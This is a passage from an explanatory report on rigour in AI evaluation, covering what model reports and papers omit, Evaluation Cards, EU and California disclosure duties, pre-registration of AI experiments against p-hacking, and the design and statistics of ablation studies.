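Readers of the short claim could think that nothing has changed since Model A, and they can't tell whether 59% is a worrying score. The longer claim shows that Model B outperforms both its predecessor and the experts, and that the developer acted on this. It is about 300 words long, but much of the text on elicitation and safeguards could cover several tests at once. A careful team would have nearly all of this information after running the test, except the threshold, which the developer must choose beforehand, and the human baseline, which is expensive.

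### What academic papers leave out

Many claims about AI reach doctors, lawyers and officials through academic papers instead of model reports. Academics usually test a finished product that someone else built, so they have fewer secrets to protect, but their papers often omit as much as model reports do. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research index for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. The September 2026 version of their audit started with 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field.

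They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the leader, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the leader grew by about four points a year.

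The size of this gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five full texts state when the researchers ran the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming zero days instead raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among papers that give a usable date, the median is 3.52. The tested models were behind the leaders under every assumption.

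The figures on configuration depend less on such assumptions. About a fifth of the relevant full texts disclose whether a reasoning mode was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. About 72% of the full texts describe the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools mention tool use. Just 1.2% report every applicable setting that the audit checked, though that share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the first months of 2026.

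Abstracts make the problem worse because about half of them draw their conclusion about "AI" in general. The exact estimate is 52.5%, with a range of 47.3% to 57.9%. This figure includes a correction for errors by the language model that read the abstracts. It flagged about 42% of them. In a comparison with human judgements, it caught about 76% of the abstracts that did generalise and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If the true share is p, then

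0.42 ≈ 0.76p + 0.05(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 0.52. Gringras and Salahshoor made the correction paper by paper, but the reasoning is the same. The human judgements came from two coders and covered only 231 papers. Using one coder's labels alone would give 50.2%, and using the other's would give 58.6%.

The two researchers also list other limits. Their search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas where they checked its coverage. They could get the full text of only a quarter of the papers they admitted, and these were not a random sample. They had planned to have an independent person settle disagreements between the two coders, but instead used a language model directed by one of the coders. Most importantly, an old model or a missing setting doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong. Someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out how often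 a better model would reverse the conclusion.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items for papers that test an existing model. The three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claim being made, and whether reasoning was on. The claim has to fit the model, so a test of a small, cheap model shouldn't lead to conclusions about the best systems. Authors could meet these three requirements in about two sentences. The other ten items, which include the sampling settings, apply where relevant. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject papers that lack the core items before sending them to review, and that funders pay for access to better models.

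The checklist fills a gap, because existing guidelines for medical AI cover clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic studies, but not simple tests of an off-the-shelf chatbot. VERSIO-AI is still a draft, and its designers expect to revise it after public comment. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028, but acknowledge that an improvement by then wouldn't prove that the checklist had caused it.

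### Joining scattered records

Even when evaluators publish the necessary details, readers may have to collect them from a benchmark paper, a leaderboard and a company blog. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe a public system they built to gather this information automatically. They object to forms such as STREAM because somebody has to fill them in, often repeating work already done for another document. Evaluators can leave fields in an Evaluation Card blank, and the system shows readers what is missing.

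Each card combines three kinds of information. Benchmark records describe what the test measures, how its designers built it and what its known limitations are. Run records contain the score, who reported it and settings such as temperature, prompt template and maximum answer length. Model records include the release date, the size and whether the weights are public.

To join them, the software first has to recognise different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then places each score in a five-level hierarchy: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH can be traced to its accuracy on the advanced questions of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Someone comparing it with another "MATH" score can then check whether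 both refer to the same questions.

Each card gives four signals rather than a grade. They show whether the basic settings for a rerun are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. Specialists see the names of the missing fields, while other readers see a plain sentence saying, for example, that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

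Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For benchmarks that test agents, no record included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

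Independent confirmation was rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for the number of questions in a benchmark.

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what evaluators published. Some of the results come from leaderboards, which may leave out settings that the original report contained. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation fields, but the researchers had matched a detailed benchmark record to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median mainly reflects how little information the system had about the other two thirds. Even so, a reader who looks up a score in public databases will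 usually not find the conditions that produced it.

### What developers have to publish

Most of this guidance is voluntary, including the AAIMES Network's guide for evaluators. Legal duties exist as well, but they are less specific.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results for regulators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, explains how to do this. Before putting such a model on the market, signatories send a model report to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. The report must describe the evaluations and their results and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories need to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

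California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A summary could meet these requirements and still omit the number of runs, the confidence intervals and the prompts.

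These duties came as voluntary disclosure was apparently shrinking. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, covering evaluation and many other subjects, such as training data. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between its two latest editions, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. The later edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall.

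### What developers can reasonably keep back

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. A report on a biological test could reveal how to complete a difficult step in making a weapon, or which prompts get past a model's safeguards. Under STREAM, developers can leave out such information without losing credit if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report what it has seen. They can also redact part of a document. In one sample question, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but still show that the model had to write a detailed protocol and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

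Independent confirmation is weaker than publication, because readers have to trust that the outside body had enough time, access and expertise. If it overlooks a mistake, nobody else can find it. This is a reason to keep the withheld part small and not to let the developer alone decide what is too sensitive to share. The developer has an interest in hiding unflattering results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

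If a developer published all of a test's questions, later models could train on them and the test would lose its value. Publishing a single question carries much less risk of leakage and would have resolved most of the doubts about Anthropic's private benchmark.

Commercial secrecy mainly concerns elicitation, because a company may have spent months on prompts and a harness that competitors would like to copy. Here too, the company can show the details to an outsider and publish a general description. But secrecy can't explain most omissions, because a competitor or an attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many questions a test contained, how wide the confidence interval was or how many days the safety team had. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid stating what would have changed their conclusion because they prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer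 can do that and still publish indicative thresholds, and revise them later if it explains why.

A developer that withholds a detail should say so, whatever the reason. If a report states that the prompts are confidential and names the institute that reviewed them, readers know whom to ask. When the prompts are missing without explanation, readers can't tell whether they were dangerous, embarrassing or never recorded.

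## How pre-registration fixes a test before its result is known

A developer can describe a test in full and still mislead readers if it chose the scoring rule or the threshold after seeing the scores. Readers cannot tell from the report alone when those choices were made. Pre-registration lets them check by comparing the published results with the plan the developer deposited beforehand.

Medicine adopted the practice first. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists and economists followed after discovering that many published findings did not hold up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated a large set of psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

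### The steps

Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding agent solves more problems when its prompt tells it to write an outline first. The team starts with a pilot on 30 problems, in which it tries several wordings of the instruction, fixes bugs in the scoring code and works out how many problems the real test needs. It keeps count of the wordings it tried and won't use those 30 problems again.

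Next, the team writes the plan, which includes the exact model version and both prompts word for word. The agent will attempt 400 new problems once with each prompt. A run that crashes will be retried once and will count as a failure if it crashes again. The team will claim an improvement only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies entirely above zero. If the plan were only to "compare the two prompts", nearly all of these choices would still be open.

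The team then files the plan with a public register, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records the date. Researchers can usually keep a plan private until they publish the results, so competitors don't see it early.

The team runs the test only after registering the plan. Something usually goes wrong, and the team can then depart from the plan as long as it tells readers. For example, if 12 of the problems turn out to have faulty answer keys, the team can drop them, but it should report this and ideally give the result both with and without them.

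The team may notice in the results that the outline helps a lot on long problems and hardly at all on short ones. Nobody predicted this, so the team reports it as exploratory, meaning an idea for another test. The planned comparison is confirmatory. Both can go in the same paper, but readers should trust the confirmatory result more.

### Twenty tests at the 5% level

Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If an effect doesn't exist, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of finding it anyway. The chance that 20 independent tests all avoid this error is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is

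1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. If the researchers publish only the test that succeeded, readers will assume that the risk was 5%. The best-of-20 benchmark score discussed earlier is inflated for the same reason.

As with that score, the problem is smaller when the tries are correlated, but a few choices can still do serious damage. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation in which researchers varied five ordinary choices, such as which of two outcomes to analyse and whether to collect more data. Varying all five together raised the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 60%. Varying choices like these until a result becomes significant is called p-hacking, and people can do it without realising.

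Researchers can name one main test in advance, which keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%. Or they can list all 20 tests in the plan and hold each to a stricter threshold of 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%. Both approaches depend on readers knowing how many tests there were.

### Why AI experiments are exposed

Vaccaro mainly discusses experiments that treat language models like human participants, such as by having them play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. A psychologist who wants to try 40 versions of an experiment on people has to recruit and pay participants for each one, which discourages fishing for results. Benchmark tests are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring rule are usually fixed. In experiments on AI agents, another run takes seconds and costs cents, and the researcher can also choose the model, prompt, temperature,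 number of retries and treatment of refusals.

In a study of people, the researcher can't see the data before filing the plan, because the participants haven't answered yet. But a released language model is always available, so someone could run hundreds of versions of a test in an afternoon, pick one that works, and then file a plan for it. The time stamp would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the plan was written before the result was known.

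The economist John Horton and his colleagues saw little point in pre-registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes a plan necessary, because expense no longer limits the search for a favorable result. She points out that researchers now widely register meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies), even though anyone can redo one at almost no cost.

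Cheap reruns make it easier for sceptics to check a result, but shared code normally covers only the published version, so rerunning it reproduces the selected result. To detect that selection, sceptics would have to try other prompts and models themselves, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do this.

She ran a simulation to show how much these choices can matter. It concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

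9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

For each one she calculated an anchoring index. Zero means no effect, a positive value means the anchor pulled the estimate towards it, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, with some above 1.0. A researcher could have selected results showing that language models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. The researcher could even have reported consistent anchoring in three models from different companies, which would look like a robustness check.

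The full range somewhat exaggerates the danger. The extremes of 2,430 noisy measurements will always look dramatic, and each specification covers only one question, while a careful study would average over several. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

### What a plan for an AI experiment should contain

Vaccaro's template adapts the usual registration form to these choices. Researchers give the exact model version, the generation settings and the limits on output length, time and retries. For a model they reach over the internet, they add the access date, since the provider may change the model without changing its name. They also include every prompt in full.

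The template also has researchers report how many prompts they tried in pilot work, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is often good practice, but readers need to know that the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the expected answer.

For each confirmatory analysis, the researcher names the outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. If another model will grade the answers, the plan includes the grader's version and instructions. The plan must also specify how to handle refusals and malformed answers. For example, if a model refuses a fifth of the questions, excluding the refusals, counting them as failures and asking again could give three different results.

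The plan should also list any robustness checks, and the researcher must report all of them. A study that plans to use three models and reports all three provides much better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. Plans can also include conditions, as in one of Vaccaro's examples, where researchers agree to switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Finally, the researcher confirms that data collection hasn't started and says whether the raw outputs and code will be public.

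Pre-registration depends largely on researchers' honesty. Someone who has already run the experiment can falsely claim they haven't, and can leave prompts out of the pilot history. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially when researchers also share their raw outputs.

### Registering a study for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol that relies less on researchers' honesty. It is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researchers develop their prompts on current models, then register the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the study on the first eligible model that comes out. They can't have tuned their prompts to this model, because it didn't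 exist when they filed the plan.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researchers could reject an inconvenient model and wait for a better one. The rule might name the model families, set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and state what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. In the second, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in 49 of the 100 pairs.

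The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations were neutral and others were leading, such as a prompt that described the dietary intervention as promising. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration would also have worked on the next model:

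mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} ÷ #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}.

H(m, c) is 1 if configuration c produces the false effect on model m and 0 otherwise. next(m, c) is the next released model that gives valid answers with c. The rate is the share of successful hacks that would have failed under the protocol.

The rate was 73.9% for the peer reviews (17 of 23 hacks) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 54% to 88% and 58% to 84%. The rate stayed at or above 60% when the researchers assumed a cheat would register the configuration that had the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With models from only one company, it was at least 50%, although some of these groups were very small. Someone who registered a study on a random day would have waited a median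 of about ten days for the next model.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a hack would fail on fresh data from the same model. The threshold for the diaries was low, since a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a standard significance test would require 59%. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts and report that the protocol still works at most others. But in their published results, about 24% of usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. If a hack's success on one model were unrelated to its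 success on the next, around 76% of the hacks would fail on the next model, close to the 72.7% they found. Many of the dietary hacks were therefore probably noise, and new data from any model might have exposed them.

The results for peer reviews were different. Only about 12% of combinations reached the 3% threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so some configurations seem to push several models in the same direction. The protocol helps in both cases because it stops the researcher from searching for a configuration that suits the final data. The experiment gives less support to the idea that hacks fail because models differ.

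To check whether the safeguard hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues also resampled the diaries to create real differences of known size. The next model confirmed these differences about as often as a second measurement with the original model did.

The registration also lets readers check the effect of a small omission. GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the filing date but was missing from the plan's list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and say it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven hacks in that analysis come from GPT 5.4. Readers can redo the count with GPT 5.3 Chat, the model released just before it. That gives five hacks, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20, so the omission did not make the protocol look better than it is.

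### When the claim is about one named model

Waiting for the next model makes sense when a claim is about language models in general, or when the model is only a tool for measuring something else. It doesn't work for a claim about one named model. If a developer says that Model B can't help plan a cyberattack, testing Model C doesn't establish whether that is true, and people may already be using Model B.

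If the model already exists, its testers need new test material, such as questions written after they register the plan, so that nobody could have tuned the prompts to those questions. The developer can instead file a plan before it finishes training the model. STREAM already gives credit for part of this when the developer records in advance which results would change its conclusion.

OpenAI provided an early example with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it registered a forecast of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training was complete. Its researchers measured how the success rate rose with computing power in models trained with at most a thousandth as much as GPT-4, then extended the curve to predict GPT-4's success rate. They left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts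 were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

A forecast like this is a demanding test because the developer can't adjust it to fit the result. But the public learned of the forecast and the result together, so readers had to trust OpenAI about when it made the forecast and whether it had made others. A copy deposited with an outside register would have established when OpenAI made the forecast and helped readers judge whether there were others.

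### Evaluations, predictive models and trials

Many evaluations don't test a hypothesis. A company may just want to know which of two models handles complaints better. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a protocol for evaluations of all kinds, aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. It has six phases:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation, what would count as success, and the available resources.
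2. Choose the methods and decide how to analyse the data.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Run pilots, collect the data and clean it.
5. Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, review what went wrong, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Carro and colleagues, unlike Vaccaro, place the main pilots after registration, so teams document any resulting changes as deviations. Teams can return to earlier phases, but the original plan stays on record. They can also register privately, for instance with a review board, if the details would be dangerous to publish.

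Carro and colleagues expect the protocol to be most useful when the results will be evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, routine tests or evaluations with very short deadlines. But a developer that gives its safety team only days to test a model could still write most of the plan before the model is ready.

The protocol is largely untested. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, but five reconstruct existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. It is still unknown whether teams that follow the protocol produce better evaluations.

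Researchers who build predictive models already have a partial safeguard, because they are supposed to save the test data for the end. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this still leaves them too much freedom to decide what the model should predict. Its example is forecasting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be nearly 100% accurate, largely because so few posts do. A model that predicts the exact number from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

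Their form therefore has two parts. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the input variables, the way they will divide the data, the measure of success and the older methods they will use for comparison. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they record how they trained it, whether they have already looked at the test data, and what has changed since the first part. They can revise the first part, but readers will see the revision.

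Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to specific choices. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, three students described steps that would reuse the test data, and two of them thought they could keep updating the registration as they did so. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that the form improves research, but it suggests that researchers need training as well as a form.

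Planning becomes more complicated when people take part. In a randomised trial of AI, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system, then compare how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials. It warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI, that colleagues in different groups may share what they learn, and that the provider may update the model during the trial. A plan can specify how the researchers will keep the model version fixed and monitor which tools each participant uses.

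In medical research, SPIRIT-AI lists what a trial protocol should state before the trial begins, including the system's intended use, how people will interact with it and how updates will be handled. CONSORT-AI covers the report written after the trial. Both assume a clinical setting and a fairly stable system, so they need adapting for general-purpose models.

The new guidance also calls for a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At that level, 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive, compared with 64% at the 5% threshold. The stricter threshold therefore partly protects against false positives even when readers don't know how many tests the researchers ran. But a trial then needs more participants to detect a real effect.

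### What psychology can tell us

The most striking evidence for pre-registration comes from a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result. This removes much of the temptation to search for a positive finding and stops editors from rejecting a study because its result is negative.

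In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

This difference is large, but it's a correlation, because nobody assigned studies to the formats at random. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, and researchers often choose to repeat findings they doubt. Other researchers may have used the format for risky ideas because it guaranteed publication. Those who chose it may also have been more careful than average. Even if the format caused the whole difference, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of writing a plan from the effect of guaranteed publication. A lower share of positive results also doesn't prove that the remaining ones are true,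 although 96% is too high to believe.

The evidence on ordinary pre-registration is more mixed. Maziarz cites a study finding that reports of about half of pre-registered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis. Another, of 300 papers, found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were common. In economics, a large comparison found less p-hacking where researchers had filed a sufficiently detailed analysis plan. These findings suggest that registration helps when the plan is specific and someone compares it with the paper, and that a vague plan achieves little.

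Machine learning researchers tried a version of the registered report at two NeurIPS workshops, in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results, and reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments. The authors then ran the experiments and could publish the outcome even if the idea had failed. The workshops showed that this kind of review is possible in the field, but not how it would change ordinary papers, because the authors were volunteers. In 2026, Vaccaro was still recommending that conferences consider a dedicated track for pre-registered studies.

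### Objections

The psychology evidence supports a common complaint that nobody checks the plans. A registration can make a weak study look rigorous to readers who notice the link but never open it. Reviewers could compare each paper with its plan, which would take far less time than rerunning the experiments. Registered reports go further by letting reviewers demand changes to the plan. Carro and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to pass off a finished study as a future one. Someone who has already collected the data can't easily agree to collect it differently.

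Researchers could also file many plans privately and publish only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo. These measures should catch casual cheating, but a determined researcher could still vary the wording or use several registers.

Some also worry that pre-registration discourages exploration. Researchers have discovered many important behaviours of AI models while looking for something else. Defenders of pre-registration answer that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. This is right in principle, but it assumes that reviewers will respect exploratory work. If journals and conferences favour confirmatory results, authors will have a reason to present an accidental discovery as a prediction, or to stick to questions whose answers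 they can safely predict.

Planning also takes work, and some of it will be wasted when the plan turns out to be wrong. Carro and colleagues argue that most of this work has to be done eventually anyway, and that it's better to discover that an expensive test has too few tasks before running it. Their argument is less persuasive for a quick experiment that costs a dollar. It seems reasonable to expect a detailed plan for a test that will decide whether a model is safe to release, and much less for an experiment that will only suggest what to try next.

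Maziarz describes a different problem that would remain even if every researcher wrote a perfect plan and followed it. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones. Researchers know roughly how a study's design affects its result, so they can choose a design that is likely to give a new answer and register it honestly. He calls this pre-hacking. In one of his examples, the sponsor of a drug trial registers a plan to enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. If 20 teams each register one test of an effect that doesn't exist, about one should appear to find it by chance, even if they all use the same design. If they choose different designs to get new results, Maziarz expects the published studies to contradict each other more often than they would by chance alone.

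His examples come mainly from psychology and medicine, but evaluators of AI have similar opportunities. A developer that knows its model does well in a particular harness can register a test in that harness, follow the plan exactly and report a flattering score. The plan would prove that the developer didn't search for the harness during the registered test, but not that the harness was a fair choice.

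Maziarz accepts that pre-registration makes individual results more credible but argues that it won't stop a whole field from producing contradictory findings. One response is to register a range of designs. Vaccaro suggests that researchers list a set of models, prompts and settings in advance, together with a rule for combining the results, and report all of them. AI researchers can do this far more easily than psychologists can, because running another configuration takes so little work. Someone still has to decide which configurations belong in the set, so it helps if critics of the claim have a say before the test begins.

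## How ablations show which part produced a result

A pre-registered test can show that a new system beats an old one, but not why. The team has usually changed several things at once, such as the prompt, the tools and the training data, and any of them could have caused the gain. To find out which, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of the system and see how the result changes.

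AI researchers borrowed ablation from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small area of an animal's brain in a controlled way, then observe what the animal can no longer do. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then disabled its units one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4.

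Researchers now use "ablation" for removing any part of a system, including a training method or a source of data. They often retrain the system without the part, which tests whether it can learn to work without it, while cutting the part out of a finished network tests whether that network relies on it. Meyes and colleagues also removed filters, the components that detect visual patterns, from a large image-recognition network. A single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer gone. The finished network had relied on those filters but could learn to work without them.

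### The main designs

In the most common design, leave-one-out, the team removes one part from the complete system, measures the drop in performance, and puts the part back before removing the next. In an add-one-in design, the team starts with the baseline and adds parts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for student researchers, describes a cumulative version, in which each new part joins those already added. Other teams add each part to the baseline on its own.

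A team can also replace a part with a simpler one, for example swapping a custom training objective for a standard one. This shows whether the particular design matters or any reasonable substitute would do. Krishnamachari considers replacement the most rigorous of these ablation methods when a natural substitute exists. Sometimes it is the only option. For example, an agent without a harness can't attempt the task, so a team can't test the harness by removing it.

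In a full factorial design, the team tests every combination of parts. With two parts, A and B, there are four combinations: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. Each additional part doubles the number.

### Parts that overlap and parts that need each other

Suppose an agent scores 70 on a programming benchmark. Its developers add a tool for searching the documentation (part A) and a prompt that summarises the documentation (part B). The two parts supply much of the same information, so either one alone raises the score to 73, and both together raise it to 74.

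Two parts might together raise a system's score 4 points above the baseline. In a leave-one-out test, removing either part lowers the score by 1 point, so neither seems to matter much. Adding either part to the baseline on its own raises the score by 3 points. The separate effects add up to 2 points in the first test and 6 in the second, but the actual gain was 4. In a cumulative test, the part added first is credited with 3 points and the other with 1, so the developers could make either part look more important by choosing the order.

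The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this by averaging over every possible order. With two parts, the credit for A is

½ × (score with A − baseline) + ½ × (score with both − score with B)
= ½ × (73 − 70) + ½ × (74 − 73) = 2.

B also gets 2 points, and the credits add up to the full gain of 4.

Now suppose that A is a tool for running code and B is a set of instructions for using that tool. The agent doesn't use the tool without the instructions, and the instructions are useless without the tool. Either part alone leaves the score at 70, and both together raise it to 74. Removing either one brings the score back to 70, so a leave-one-out test counts the same 4 points twice, once for each part. If each part is instead added on its own, the score doesn't change and both look worthless.

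| | Overlapping parts | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 70 | 70 |
| Score with A only | 73 | 70 |
| Score with B only | 73 | 70 |
| Score with both | 74 | 74 |
| Drop when either part is removed | 1 | 4 |
| Gain when either part is added alone | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley credit for each part | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley credit is the same in both cases, but dropping one of the overlapping parts to simplify the system loses only a point, while dropping one of the parts that need each other loses the whole gain. It is therefore best to publish all four scores, not just the credits.

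Overlap also occurs in real networks. When Meyes and colleagues disabled pairs of units in their digit network, accuracy fell by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each unit alone. Each unit had partly compensated for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understated their importance.

### How many runs an ablation needs

Training and testing involve randomness, so researchers repeat each run with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. A system with five removable parts has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, needs 160 runs with five seeds each. A leave-one-out design needs only 30, because it tests the complete system and the five versions with one part missing.

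A compromise that needs fewer runs, 60 in total, is to test the baseline and each part alone as well. If removing a part lowers performance by much more or much less than adding it to the baseline raises it, that part interacts with at least one other. Krishnamachari also suggests fractional factorial designs, which test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

In a full factorial design, every run helps to measure every part. With five parts, half of the 32 combinations contain part A and half don't, so one run of each combination gives a comparison of 16 runs with 16. The resulting estimate of A's average effect is more precise than a leave-one-out estimate from 30 runs, where each comparison is five runs against five. But the average includes combinations that nobody would use, and with only one run of each, it is hard to tell a complicated interaction from noise.

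Noise is a serious problem in ablations because the effect of one part is usually smaller than the effect of the whole system. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the team runs each version three times. The standard error of the difference between two versions is

√(0.8²/3 + 0.8²/3) ≈ 0.65.

A 1-point drop is then only about 1.5 standard errors. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. The 4-point gain over the baseline is about six standard errors, so the experiment can clearly show that the system works without showing whether either part matters on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point drop, the team would need ten or eleven runs of each version.

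Krishnamachari warns that teams often run ablations on a single seed under a single set of conditions. He recommends giving ablations the same seeds, conditions and confidence intervals as the main result, and correcting for the number of parts tested. Readers also need to know about any ablation runs the team discarded.

### Gains that came from tuning

Removing parts one by one won't reveal the unequal tuning described earlier, in which authors choose settings more carefully for a new method than for the old one. The extra tuning stays in place throughout, although it can affect the result more than the parts removed.

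Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list the failure to identify the source of a gain among four common faults in the field. They suspect that authors add complexity to please reviewers, who value technical novelty. Many papers propose several changes without testing them separately, although sometimes only one is responsible for the improvement. Such a paper appears to contain more work than usual, even though its authors skipped the necessary ablations.

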